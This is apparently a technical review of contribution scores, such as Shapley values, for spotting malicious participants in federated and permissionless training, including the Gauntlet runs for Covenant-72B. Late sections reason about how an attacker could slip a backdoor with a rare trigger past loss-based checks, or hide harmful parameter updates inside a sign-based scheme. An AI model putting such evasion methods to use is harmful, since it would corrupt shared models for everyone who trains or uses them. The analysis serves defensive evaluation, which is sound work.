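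Another way is stratified sampling, in which the server draws a fixed number of orders for each position a participant can take. In the one-number example, one order per position would give the attacker's exact Shapley value, because its effect depends only on how many honest participants came before it. In a real round the effect also depends on which participants they are, so some noise remains.

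The server can also stop evaluating each order early, once adding more participants hardly changes the accuracy. This saves the most computation when participants hold similar data. But it skips the late positions, where the group is most like the one whose updates the server will combine.

Otmani and colleagues derive a bound on the number of orders needed for a given precision, but they do not report how many they used. Readers therefore cannot tell how much computation the scores required or how noisy they are.

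### The cost for ten participants

Ten participants can join in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders, but these orders pass through only $2^{10}$ = 1,024 distinct groups, including the empty one.

Exact values take 1,024 evaluations per round, or 102,400 over 100 rounds, with the usual shortcut of recombining the round's stored updates. The shortcut also changes what the value means, because all the updates start from a model that every participant helped to shape. The value measures a contribution to this round, not how a group would have done if it had trained alone from the beginning.

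Sampling reduces the count further. Every order starts with the empty group and ends with the full one, so the server evaluates those two once and needs at most nine more evaluations per order. Twenty orders need at most 20 × 9 + 2 = 182 evaluations. If the server stops each order after five participants, the maximum falls to 20 × 5 + 2 = 102, compared with 11 for leave-one-out.

GTG-Shapley (Liu et al., 2022) uses recombined updates, sampled orders and early stopping. It also skips rounds in which the global model barely changed, giving every participant a value of zero. This is sensible for paying honest participants, but it can miss attackers. If two honest participants send −1 and two attackers send +1, the average is zero and the model doesn't change, so the method would skip a round in which the attackers cancelled all the honest updates.

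Exact Shapley values take too long to compute when there are many participants, so some shortcut is needed. *Towards Fair, Robust and Efficient Client Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that computing exact values for eight participants took 292 seconds per round, compared with 18 seconds for leave-one-out. Eight participants form 256 subsets, so each subset took a little over a second. At the same speed, exact values for FedSV's twenty participants would take about two weeks per round.

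### From a score to an exclusion

FedSV's running score is $\alpha$ times the old score plus $\beta$ times the new Shapley value. Otmani and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.7 and do not state $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, so that the weights add up to one, the latest round accounts for 70% of the score, the one before it for 21%, and all earlier rounds for 9%. Weighting recent rounds this heavily does little to average out noise, but it also stops an attacker from relying on good scores from earlier rounds.

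To form the clusters, the server sorts the scores and tries every place to cut the list in two. It picks the cut that minimizes the sum of squared distances between the scores and their cluster means. (The paper's formula maximizes this sum, evidently by mistake.) The server accepts the cut if it lowers the sum by at least $\lambda$, a penalty for having a second cluster, and otherwise keeps all participants. Unlike the rejection rules of Fang and colleagues, this procedure does not require the server to know the number of attackers.

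In the experiments, however, $\lambda$ was zero. Splitting any set of unequal numbers at the best point lowers the sum of squares, so with no penalty the server excludes someone in practically every round, even if everyone is honest. For example, the four honest participants who sent −0.2, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.8 to a model at 1 have Shapley values of −0.01, +0.14, +0.26 and +0.36. The sum of squares is 0.075 with one cluster and 0.016 with the best two, so the server would drop the participants who sent −0.2 and −0.4, although either update alone would improve the model.

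With more participants, the loss of honest ones can be just as large. If honest scores follow a normal distribution, the best cut is at the mean, and the server discards about half of an entirely honest group. A higher $\lambda$ would prevent this, but the server would have to set it without knowing how widely honest scores vary. The problem does not appear in the experiments because at least four of the twenty participants were always malicious.

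### Twenty participants, up to half of them malicious

Otmani and colleagues tested FedSV on MNIST with a small convolutional network. Each of the 20 participants had images of only three of the ten digits, and between 4 and 10 participants were attackers. The attackers reversed the sign of their models' weights, which leaves their size unchanged and so evades defences that look for unusually large updates. The researchers ran each setting 20 times, with 100 rounds per run.

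The experiments compared FedSV with the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, which averages the several updates that Krum ranks highest instead of keeping only one. One version of Multi-Krum was given the number of attackers, and the other was run as if half the participants were malicious.

With 40% attackers, FedSV's loss was close to that of plain averaging without any attack. Multi-Krum did as well when given the number of attackers and noticeably worse otherwise, while the median failed to converge. With about half the participants malicious (50% in the text, 55% in a caption), only FedSV trained a useful model. Otmani and colleagues count a defence as successful if it reaches 80% of the accuracy of plain averaging without attackers, and FedSV did so in every run. They also found that the Shapley values of malicious and honest participants separated early in training.

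A Shapley value based on test accuracy can be high for a useful update even if the update is unusual, whereas Multi-Krum can reject it. When Multi-Krum was not given the number of attackers, it was less accurate with 20% attackers than with 40%. In the 20% setting, the attackers held half of the images of 0, 1 and 2. Honest participants with those digits then sent updates unlike most others, and Multi-Krum never selected them, so the model failed to recognize those three digits.

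FedSV had test images and none of the baselines did, so the comparison doesn't show how much of this success is due to the Shapley value. When half the participants are malicious, a rule that only compares updates has no majority to rely on, but a server with correctly labelled images can check which half is right. Leave-one-out or an add-one score could use the same images, but neither was among the baselines.

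Sign-flipping is also an easy test for an accuracy score. Averaging a model with its exact negative gives zero, so each attacker can cancel about one honest participant. The attackers did not try to raise their own scores, even though they can know the aggregation rule under the threat model. Otmani and colleagues say that results were similar for random noise and for a backdoor, but they omit them for lack of space.

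### The same attackers under three scores

An earlier evaluation at Delft University of Technology, *An Exploratory Analysis on Users' Contributions in Federated Learning* (Huang, Talbi and colleagues, 2020), compared Shapley values with leave-one-out. Four participants trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, each with 6,000 randomly chosen images. Up to three of them were attackers, who gave each image a random wrong label with a probability of 10%, 30%, 50% or 100%.

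The researchers computed three scores, all based on accuracy. "Influence" is the leave-one-out score. "Reputation" is the share of five rounds in which the leave-one-out score was positive. The third is the Shapley value, which takes little compute to calculate exactly for four participants.

On average, honest participants scored higher than attackers on Shapley value, influence and reputation. The Shapley value separated the two groups best and fell most steadily as the attackers corrupted more labels. Influence separated them worst. With three attackers, its values were almost the same whether the attackers corrupted 10% or 50% of their labels. Reputation was in between, which suggests that even a crude count over several rounds removes some of the noise in a single leave-one-out score.

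These figures are separate averages for honest participants and attackers, so they do not show how often a participant flagged by a threshold would be an attacker. An attacker who corrupts 10% of its labels leaves the other 90% correct and may well help the model. Huang and colleagues conclude that contribution scores do not necessarily detect malicious behaviour and call for new scores designed with attacks in mind.

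### The tenfold attacker

Zhang and colleagues found much less separation. They divided MNIST evenly among eight participants, one of whom multiplied its trained model's parameters by a factor such as ten. Under plain averaging, leave-one-out did not reveal the attacker. The attacker's exact Shapley value was slightly lower than the others', but they call the difference hardly significant. They conclude that neither score can detect the attack if the server uses a traditional aggregation rule with no defence.

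| | FedSV test | Delft test | Tenfold-attacker test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 4 | 8 |
| Attackers | 4 to 10 | up to 3 | 1 |
| Data | MNIST, three digits each | CIFAR-10, random shares | MNIST, even shares |
| Attack | reverses the sign of the weights | trains on wrong labels | multiplies parameters, for example by ten |
| Shapley values | sampled | exact | exact |
| Separation | clear, and early in training | clear on average | barely visible |

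Several differences between the tests should have made the tenfold attacker easier to find, so they can't explain the disagreement. Exact Shapley values have no sampling noise, evenly distributed data reduce the differences between honest participants, and each participant has more influence in a group of eight than in a group of twenty.

The most likely explanation is that the attack did little harm to accuracy. Suppose the eight trained models are about the same before one participant multiplies its model's weights by ten. The average is then 17/8, or about 2.1, times an honest model. In a typical image network, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number scales the outputs without changing their ranking, apart from the effect of the constant terms that most networks add in each layer. The enlarged model would therefore still recognise most digits. The attacker supplies 10/17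 of the average and outweighs the other seven combined, but on evenly divided data its own model is about as good as theirs.

A sign-flipped model, in contrast, cancels what the honest participants have learned. If this explanation is right, the attacker had little effect on accuracy, and the scores correctly reflected that. Zhang and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the attacked model, which would show whether the explanation holds. Validation loss might have exposed the attack, because a model with enlarged outputs is far too confident when it is wrong.

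They rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1 with min-max scaling and softmax, then averaged them over rounds, which may have hidden some of the difference. If softmax came last, the highest score in a round could be at most 2.7 times the lowest. But an attacker who clearly scored lowest in every round would still have averaged about 0.05, compared with 0.14 for each of the seven others. Rescaling alone would therefore not make a consistent gap almost disappear, though it does hide whether the attacker's original score was negative.

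In their other experiments, Zhang and colleagues used an aggregation rule called FedTruth, which gives less weight to updates far from an estimated consensus. FedTruth reduced the lone attacker's weight to almost nothing, and leave-one-out and Shapley values again failed to single out the attacker. This failure is much weaker evidence against the two scores, since a participant with almost no weight can do little harm to the model. The results on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, are more worrying because both scores rated the attackers above the honest participants when there were two or three attackers. This may be because enlarging a useful update speeds up learning in the first 10 to 30 rounds, and the researchers ran only those rounds.

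Zhang and colleagues propose FRECA, which scores participants by their distance from FedTruth's consensus and needs no validation data. This method easily detects an update enlarged tenfold, whether or not the update is harmful. Scoring by distance can also penalize honest participants. In a test with no attackers, six participants had images from one class each and two had images from two classes. The two with more varied data received the lowest aggregation weights.

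### Adding filters to the score

Newer systems surround the Shapley value with other defences. Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CHG*, also change what it measures. Their server has no validation data, so each participant sends two extra items, its training loss and the gradient for the last layer of the network. The server multiplies the gradient by the loss to get a vector $x_i$, and the value of a group $S$ is

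$$U(S) = \|\alpha\|^2 - \left\| \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} x_i - \alpha \right\|^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the average vector over all participants. A group has a high value if its own average is close to everyone's. Because the function is quadratic, there is a formula for the Shapley value, and the server doesn't have to evaluate any groups.

The score includes the loss because gradients shrink near the end of training, which makes honest and malicious updates hard to tell apart. Che and colleagues expect an attacker's loss to stay high because its false labels conflict with what the model has learned from everyone else. Early in training, two filters run before scoring. One removes updates that point away from the average update, and the other removes roughly the lowest quarter of participants, ranked by the similarity of their last-layer gradients.

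In the main test, two of ten participants labelled CIFAR-10 images of dogs as cats. The table gives averages over rounds 21 to 50. The attack success rate is how often the attackers got the error they wanted.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on dogs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 47.1% | 19.5% | 60.5% |
| Shapley score alone | 67.3% | 0.01% | 52.6% |
| Filters alone | 33.1% | 35.8% | 61.3% |
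| Filters and score | 18.8% | 49.9% | 60.5% |

On its own, the score was worse than no defence. Che and colleagues explain that the attackers took over the early rounds and built up high scores. The reference point $\alpha$ does not prevent this, because it includes the attackers' vectors and gives more weight to participants with high losses. After the filters had dealt with the early rounds, however, adding the score reduced attack success from 33.1% to 18.8%.

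That benefit depended on the data and on the filter. With the score behind a Krum filter, attack success on CIFAR-10 was 20.8%, about half of Multi-Krum's 42.0%. But the same combination had higher attack success than Multi-Krum alone on images of steel defects (53.9% versus 46.0%) and on medical images (10.4% versus 9.4%). The full system had the lowest attack success on all three data sets, so the choice of filters mattered at least as much as the score.

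The system also relies on participants to report their own training loss. An attacker could report a falsely low loss, which a server without validation data could not check directly. These problems do not apply to FedSV's score, which uses the same averaging formula but measures accuracy on images the attackers do not control.

### Adding votes, clipping and noise

*SI-ChainFL* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is a system for railway departments that want to forecast passenger numbers without pooling their data. Its value function combines how well a group's model predicts rare surges in passengers, how varied the group's data are, and how clean those data are. The last two depend partly on summaries that participants compute from their own records, so a dishonest participant could misstate them.

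In place of a central server, the system uses a committee of computers called validators, which score the participants and agree on each new model through a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. To save time, the validators merge participants with similar effects on rare events and estimate Shapley values for the resulting groups. They also approximate a group's predictions by adding up the changes that each member would cause alone. If performance were the sum of such changes, a participant would contribute the same amount regardless of the order in which participants were added, and its Shapley value would equal its add-one score. The system's cut-offs and limits on predictions bring back some interaction between participants, but much less than evaluating a recombined model would. The method took about half as long as ordinary random sampling on CIFAR-10 and an eighth as long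 on the railway data.

The score is only one of several protections. The validators also vote on which updates to accept, and the aggregation rule limits the length of each update, so even an attacker with a good score can move the model only a limited distance. Participants add random noise to their updates for privacy. Participants whom the committee rejects do not receive the new model.

Zhao and colleagues tested SI-ChainFL with 100 participants, some of whom trained on wrong labels. As the share of attackers rose from 10% to 90%, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 66.8% to 65.3%. FLTrust, which uses trusted data on the server but no Shapley values, fell from 67.9% to 56.1%, and plain averaging fell from 63.8% to 6.8%. At 90% attackers, FLTrust therefore closes most of the gap between plain averaging and SI-ChainFL without a Shapley score. The remaining nine points could come from SI-ChainFL's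 Shapley score, its votes, its limits on updates or some combination, since this comparison covers only complete systems.

Some of the figures are also hard to explain. On all four data sets in the accuracy comparison, SI-ChainFL was more accurate when 90% of participants mislabelled their data than when 50% did, although there were only a fifth as many honest participants. Plain averaging reached 1.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 90% of participants only re-sent old updates, far below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

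## A language model trained by anonymous participants: Gauntlet and Covenant-72B

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the participants and created the attackers themselves, whereas Gauntlet scores participants nobody has chosen. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gauntlet let anyone with an internet connection help train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model, and paid participants by how much their updates improved it. A later version selected the updates for Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model. Both runs produced working models, but neither measured how many attackers Gauntlet catches.

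### An open network that pays by score

Gauntlet ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays tokens for computing work. Participants registered on the blockchain without approval or identification. Each stored its updates in a cloud folder and published the key for reading it, so everyone could see the others' updates.

In each round, participants train on public web text and upload their updates within a short time window. A validator scores some of the updates and posts the scores, which determine the payments, to the blockchain. The validator also announces which updates to use, and every participant downloads those and applies them to its own copy of the model, so no central server merges the updates.

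This setting avoids two problems of ordinary federated learning. The training text is public, so the validator has plenty of validation data. Honest participants also have similar data, because they all draw on the same collection. But participants can easily copy each other's public updates, and payment gives them a reason to. One person can also register several times.

Bittensor can combine the scores of several validators, who stake tokens that they can lose for dishonest or faulty work. But in the version Lidin and colleagues describe, the validator with the most staked tokens decided alone which updates to include.

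### The loss before and after one update

The validator takes the current model $\theta$, measures its loss $L$ on a random batch of text $D$, applies one participant's update $\Delta_p$ with a small step size $\beta$, and measures the loss again:

$$\text{LossScore}(p) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta \Delta_p, D)$$

The formula subtracts the update because participants send gradients, which point toward higher loss. If performance $v$ is minus the loss, the first term is $-v(\text{nobody})$ and the second is $+v(\{p\})$, so this is an add-one score that uses no other participant's update.

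The step is smaller than the one used in training because a single update is noisier than an average of many. Lidin and colleagues found that large steps often gave negative scores and inconsistent rankings. In the one-number model, where the value is 1 and the loss is its square, a proposed move of −3 would take the model to −2 and raise the loss from 1 to 4. A third of that move would take the model to 0 and lower the loss to 0. The smaller step therefore rewards an update for having the right direction, even if the full update would go too far.

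An add-one score needs only the update being scored. For each participant it scores, Gauntlet measures the loss before and after the update on two batches, one random and one assigned to that participant, which makes 20 measurements for five participants. The number of measurements grows with the number of participants scored, whereas for exact Shapley values it grows with the number of groups they could form. Leave-one-out also takes little compute, but the validator has to collect and combine all the updates before it can score any of them.

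Unlike a leave-one-out score, Gauntlet's score also doesn't shrink as more participants join, and attackers with near-identical updates can't mask one another.

### What happens when updates meet

The disadvantage is that the score can't measure how updates interact. This matters in the 1.2-billion-parameter run because Gauntlet averaged the selected updates and then kept only the sign of each value, so every parameter moved up or down by exactly the learning rate.

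Suppose a model has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, both at 0, and its loss is $(x + y - 1)^2$, which is 1 at the start. One participant's update raises $x$ and another's raises $y$. With a test step of 0.5, either update alone lowers the loss to 0.25, so both score +0.75. If the learning rate is 1, the combined update raises both parameters to 1 and the loss returns to 1, so the model hasn't improved even though both participants scored well.

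Real learning rates are far smaller, and with small steps the combined effect of different updates is closer to the sum of their separate effects. But copies remain a problem at any step size. If five participants submit the same good update, each gets the full score, although four of them contribute no new work. Gauntlet therefore needs a separate test for copying.

### Ranks instead of raw scores

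The loss scores vary greatly from one round to the next, even for a participant who does the same thing every time. The validator can also score only a few participants per round, so two participants may be scored in different rounds. Comparing their raw averages could reward the one scored in easier rounds.

Lidin and colleagues noticed that the order of participants within a round was more reliable than their scores, and that participants who processed more data tended to rank higher. Gauntlet therefore treats each round as a match between the participants it scores. It feeds their ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, which raises a player's rating after a better-than-expected result and lowers it after a worse one. If one participant scores 0.004 and another 0.002 in a good round, and they score −0.001 and −0.003 in a bad one, the first participant wins both matches.

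Ranking removes noise that affects everyone in a round, but it also hides how harmful an update is. Lidin and colleagues say that poor updates get highly negative scores, which lets the system quickly reduce the weight of malicious participants. But the rating records only the rank, so an update that would ruin the model gets the same result, last of five, as an honest one that is slightly less useful than the other four.

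It also brings back the comparison between participants that the add-one score avoided. A participant who improves the model in every round can still have a low rating if others improve it more. That is reasonable for a system designed to pay the best contributors, but it makes a low rating poor evidence of an attack.

### The test on assigned data

To catch copying, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own portion of the training text in every round. A model that has just trained on a text should improve more on that text than on others. The validator computes the loss score once on the participant's assigned text and once on random text, and records +1 if the assigned score is higher and −1 if it is lower. A running average of these results, $\mu$, shows whether the participant has been doing its assigned work:

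$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma \mu_p + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big(\text{LossScore}_{\text{assigned}} - \text{LossScore}_{\text{random}}\big)$$

The constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines how long past results count. An honest participant who passes 80% of its tests ends up with a $\mu$ of about 0.6. A participant who copies another's update has not trained on its own assigned text, so it passes about half the time and its $\mu$ stays near 0. The overall score is $\mu$ times the OpenSkill rating, so copying a highly rated update earns little.

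The same test makes it less profitable to register twice and upload one update under both names, since the update would normally match only one of the two assignments. But a person could train one update on both assigned portions and submit it twice. Both copies should tend to pass, because the test checks only whether the update lowers the loss more on the assigned text than on random text. This weakness is an inference from the formula. Comparing the uploads directly would reveal exact duplicates.

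The payment rule discourages people from splitting their computing power among several registrations. Gauntlet subtracts the lowest score from everyone's and squares the results before dividing up the tokens, so the lowest scorer gets nothing, however useful its update. If one participant is 10 points above the lowest and ten others are 1 point above it, the first gets 100 shares and the other ten get 10 in total.

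None of these checks reveals a participant's intentions, so a poisoner who trains on the assigned text and then adds something harmful can pass the copying test as easily as an honest participant.

### Cheap checks, and the top fifteen

The loss tests are too slow to run on every participant, so the validator checks a larger group for simpler faults. It penalises those who upload nothing, miss the time window or send data in the wrong format. Each failure multiplies $\mu$ by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it to less than a quarter of its original value.

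Participants also send two values from each of the model's parameter tables, and the validator compares them with its own copy. Every round moves each parameter by exactly the learning rate, so the validator can divide the average difference by the learning rate to estimate how many steps a participant has missed, which Gauntlet limits to three.

This estimate is rough because upward and downward moves partly cancel. If the directions of three missed steps were independent, the average difference would be only 1.5 steps. A participant three steps behind could therefore pass this check and would have to be detected from its loss rating.

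Finally, the validator selects the 15 participants with the highest overall scores. Only their updates count, all with equal weight. Each update is rescaled to the same length before averaging, so no participant can dominate by sending enormous values. The validator includes the current top 15 in the low-compute checks every round, so it can quickly replace a participant that fails.

### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

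Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train the model, Templar-1B, for 20,000 rounds on FineWebEdu, a collection of educational web pages. The standard training script processed about 400,000 tokens, or pieces of words, per participant per round. Participants could change the script, and each round left enough time to process more tokens.

Fifteen participants trained the comparison model with AdamW, a standard method. Each processed 400,000 tokens per round, for a total of 120 billion tokens over 20,000 rounds. Templar-1B's loss fell faster in the first half of the run, which suggests that payment led participants to process more data or tune their settings. By the end, the two models performed about equally on three standard tests. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag. Templar-1B scored 71.4% on PIQA and 59.2% on ARC-Easy, and the comparison model scored 71.9% and 58.9%.

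The comparison is per round rather than per token. Nobody controlled how much text the participants processed, and Lidin and colleagues estimate the total at 100 to 200 billion tokens. Templar-1B may therefore have needed considerably more text to reach the same result.

The validators scored five participants per round, while 15 contributed to the model. Even if those 15 were the only participants, each would have been scored in only a third of the rounds on average. If a participant with a good rating sent a harmful update, there would be at least a two-in-three chance that nobody measured its effect on the loss. If the validators did score the update, one last place would lower the participant's rating but might not remove it from the top 15.

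Lidin and colleagues also simulated three participants. One followed the standard script, another processed 800,000 tokens per round instead of 400,000, and the third paused for three rounds and then continued from its outdated model. The raw loss scores fluctuated, but the ratings soon placed the participant with extra data highest, the standard one in the middle, and the one with the outdated model lowest.

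These simulations support using ranks to distinguish more useful work from less useful work. None of the three participants tried to harm the model or copied an update, and the one with the outdated model did not try to hide its fault. A deliberate attacker can adapt to the score, so the ease of finding an outdated model is weak evidence that Gauntlet would easily find an attacker.

### Covenant-72B

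*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a run with a model 60 times as large, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Nobody needed permission to join, but participants were expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which are made for data centres.

Sending full updates for such a model over ordinary internet connections would take too long. With a training method called SparseLoCo, participants take 30 training steps on their own before they upload anything. They then divide most of the update into blocks of 4,096 values and send only the 64 largest in each, reduced to two bits apiece. What they leave out carries over to later rounds. This makes the uploads more than 146 times smaller. A typical round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication.

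Gauntlet again scored a subset of participants by the loss before and after their updates, kept OpenSkill ratings and compared assigned with unassigned text. SparseLoCo applies the average update without reducing it to signs, so an oversized update could do more damage than before. The system therefore scaled updates relative to their median length. If 17 updates have the same length after scaling, each supplies about 6% of the total, whatever its original size. Scaling would have limited the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' test that multiplied its parameters by ten, even if the attacker went undetected. It does not protect against an update of normal length that points in a harmful direction.

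At least 70 participants contributed over the run. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of those updates went into the model. Up to 20 could be included per round, so the limit alone probably doesn't explain why about a third were left out. Lidin and colleagues say that Gauntlet filtered out low-quality updates and suspected copies, but they don't give separate numbers for these, for technical failures or for attacks, so the average of 7.5 updates left out per round can't be used as a count of attackers.

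The table compares the finished base model with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it in a data centre on 2 trillion tokens. The figures are accuracies measured without worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8% | 57.4% |
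| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.6% | 82.6% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 80.6% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9% | 80.4% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science facts) | 44.0% | 49.4% |

Covenant-72B did better on two of the seven tests with about half as much training text. Its lead on MMLU came from a final training phase on selected data, including instructions, code and mathematics. This phase used little more than 1% of the tokens and raised the score from 62.5% to 67.1%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not control for differences in data and training methods. The comparison still shows that open participation did not prevent the training of a competent model, at least by 2023 standards.

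### What a good model says about attackers

A good final model could mean that Gauntlet stopped many attackers or that there were few or none to stop. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many participants were malicious, or run the same training with and without Gauntlet while some participants attacked. Neither paper reports such an experiment.

Serious attackers were probably rare. A participant in the larger run needed expensive hardware and earned tokens for useful work, so sabotage meant giving up income. Participants who wanted money without doing the work were more likely, and Gauntlet's test on assigned data is meant to catch them. Averaging the updates and giving them equal lengths could also have limited the damage without identifying anyone, since both reduce the influence of any one participant.

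Lidin and colleagues report that rescaling updates to equal length greatly reduced the impact of faulty or malicious participants in practice, though they give no figures. They also concede that the scores may fail to detect a malicious participant, and that a single bad update can do damage before the system lowers that participant's weight. Their example of such damage is an update so large that it disrupts the average the first time it is included. Rescaling addresses the size of such an update, but a harmful update of ordinary size can still do damage before the weight drops.

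The use of signs in the 1.2-billion-parameter run leaves another gap, which follows from the formulas but is not tested in either paper. The validator scored only the signs of an update's values, so their sizes did not affect the score. But the run averaged the updates before taking signs, so sizes did affect the average. An attacker could send tiny values with helpful signs for most parameters and put nearly all the length of its update into harmful values for a few. Only a small number of signs would count against it in the score, but it would outweigh the other participants on those parameters. If the 14 honest updates were spread evenly over the model, a rough calculation shows that the attacker could control up to one parameter in 196, or about 6 million, even where all 14 agreed on the opposite direction. Each of these parameters could move only by the learning rate per round, and it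 is unknown whether that would be enough to do noticeable harm.

A backdoor, which makes a model err only on inputs the attacker has chosen, would probably not show up in Gauntlet's scores. This too is an inference, since neither run tested one. The validator measures the loss on random web text. If the attacker's trigger phrase appears in one document in a million and the validator tests 100 documents, the chance that any of them contains the phrase is about one in 10,000. An invented phrase would not appear at all. For the same reason, the backdoor would not show up in the standard tests in the table.

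The backdoor might slightly raise the attacker's loss on ordinary text. The simulation with double data suggests that the attacker could compensate by processing more text, which raises a participant's rating. An attacker with enough hardware could then stay among the selected participants and be paid. It is less clear whether the backdoor would survive compression and averaging with about 16 honest updates.

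Some later work describes Gauntlet more confidently than its developers do. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026), a research agenda, credits it with "securely rewarding" anonymous participants, but the citation adds no evidence about attacks.

*SENTINEL* (2026) shows what such evidence could look like, though for a different kind of training. There, each computer holds only some of the model's layers, and a malicious one can corrupt the intermediate results it passes to the next. The defence checks these results and reached F1 scores above 90% in realistic training scenarios. F1 combines the share of flagged computers that are malicious with the share of malicious computers that are flagged, so it can be calculated only when the experimenters know which computers are malicious. The Gauntlet papers report no comparable figure.

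### From shared updates to competing models

Covenant AI, the company behind both runs, left Bittensor in April 2026. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), its founder Sam Dare accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling the network while claiming that nobody did, and of suspending token payments to Covenant's projects. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves, who co-wrote the Gauntlet paper, replied that he had no power to suspend payments and had only sold some of his tokens. The dispute was about governance rather than poisoned updates, but control also matters for this kind of scoring because whoever runs the leading validator decides whose updates enter the model.

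Steeves then replaced Gauntlet on the part of the network where it had run. In TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026), which strongly favours his side, he calls the old mechanism limited because it forced everyone onto the same hardware. The expected eight B200 processors give his claim some support, but the Gauntlet paper says that participants could choose their hardware and improve their set-up.

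The new system, Teutonic, compares whole models instead of combining updates. A participant takes the current best model, tries to improve it by any method, and submits the result as a challenger. According to the model card for dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, both models then process the same text sequences, and the challenger wins only if a statistical lower bound on its average improvement in loss exceeds a set margin. Between June and August 2026, challengers won 203 of 2,163 contests.

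Comparing the models on identical text removes much of the noise that Gauntlet handled with ranks. At the significance level of 0.001, a well-calibrated test would produce only about two wins by chance, even if no challenger had exceeded the margin. Interactions between updates are no longer a problem, because the network adopts the same model that passed the test. dendriteholdings reports an average of 62.3% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B, but according to the model card, nobody has independently reproduced these results.

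The change probably makes backdoors a greater risk. The test still measures the loss on a sample of text, so a backdoor with a rare trigger can escape it. Covenant-72B averaged each update with about 16 others, which might have weakened a backdoor. In Teutonic, a winning challenger replaces the entire model, and the next participants start from that model, including any backdoor it contains.

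## Scoring participants whose updates are encrypted

In the Gauntlet runs, anyone could read the updates, which did little harm because the training text was public. Hospitals and banks can't share their updates so openly. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues mention Deep Leakage from Gradients, an attack that extracts training data from updates, and say that the law often prohibits exposing individual updates in regulated fields. Secure aggregation hides individual updates by showing the server only their sum. But the server then can't remove one participant's update from the model, so it can't compute a leave-one-out score.

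In a common form of secure aggregation, each pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two participants have updates of −1 and +1 and agree on 7, they send 6 and −6. If the random numbers are drawn from a large enough range, neither message reveals an update, but the messages still add up to 0, the sum of the updates.

Each participant still knows its own update and can subtract it from the new model. Therefore, only participant $i$ can compute its own leave-one-out score, so a poisoner would be reporting its own score to the server.

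### Four models and the Fair-Private score

In *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, from February 2026, Jaramillo Velez and colleagues ask how much of the Shapley value survives under these conditions. Participant $i$ can test four models:

- the model at the start of the round
- the starting model plus $i$'s share of the average update
- the new model, with everyone's updates
- the new model without $i$'s share

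Everyone else, including the server, can test only the starting model and the new one. A group of nine participants can together test 20 of the 512 models needed to compute an exact Shapley value.

Leave-one-out uses two of the four models and the add-one score uses the other two. The Fair-Private score averages the two scores and rescales the results so that they add up to the performance of the new model:

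$$a(i) = \frac{\text{LOO}(i) + \text{Add}(i)}{2}, \qquad \text{FP}(i) = \frac{a(i)}{\sum_j a(j)}\, v(\text{all})$$

In the one-number model with three honest participants and an attacker, $v$ is 1 minus the loss and each update has a weight of one quarter. The attacker's leave-one-out score is −0.19 and its add-one score is −0.56, so its average is −0.375. Each honest participant averages +0.375. The four averages already add up to 0.75, the performance of the new model, so rescaling leaves them unchanged.

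These averages are also the exact Shapley values if every update keeps its weight of one quarter in every group. When the loss is quadratic, an update's effect changes linearly with the sum of the updates already applied, so the average of its effects when applied first and last equals its average effect over all positions. A neural network's loss is not quadratic, but this may explain why adding one measurement to leave-one-out improves it so much.

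The rescaling is risky for finding attackers, though, because it can reverse the ranking. Suppose three participants have averages of −0.06, +0.02 and +0.02, and the new model's accuracy is 0.60. The averages add up to −0.02, so the server multiplies each by 0.60/(−0.02) = −30. The harmful participant then scores +1.8 and the other two −0.6. With accuracy as $v$, the ranking reverses exactly when the harm outweighs the good. If $v$ is minus the loss, it reverses in ordinary rounds, where the sum is positive, because $v(\text{all})$ is negative. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues discuss only the case in which the sum is zero. A server looking for attackers would do better to use the unscaled averages.

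### Scores inferred from everyone else's reports

Fair-Private still depends on participants to report their own scores truthfully. The paper's other score, Everybody-Else, is meant to remove that dependence. Each participant $j$ estimates how much all the others contributed, by averaging two differences:

$$r(j) = \frac{[v(\text{all}) - v(\{j\})] + [v(\text{all without } j) - v(\text{nobody})]}{2}$$

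The server scores participant $i$ by adding up the reports from everyone else:

$$\text{EE}(i) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2} \sum_{j \neq i} r(j)$$

It then rescales the scores so that they add up to $v(\text{all})$, as before. Participant $i$ is the only one covered by every report in the sum, so the sum should mostly reflect $i$'s contribution.

In the paper's example with three participants, A adds 0 to any group, B adds 1 and C adds 2, for a total of 3. B reports that A and C together contributed 2, and C reports that A and B together contributed 1. A's score is therefore (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4, a quarter of the total, although A contributed nothing. B scores 1 and C scores 5/4.

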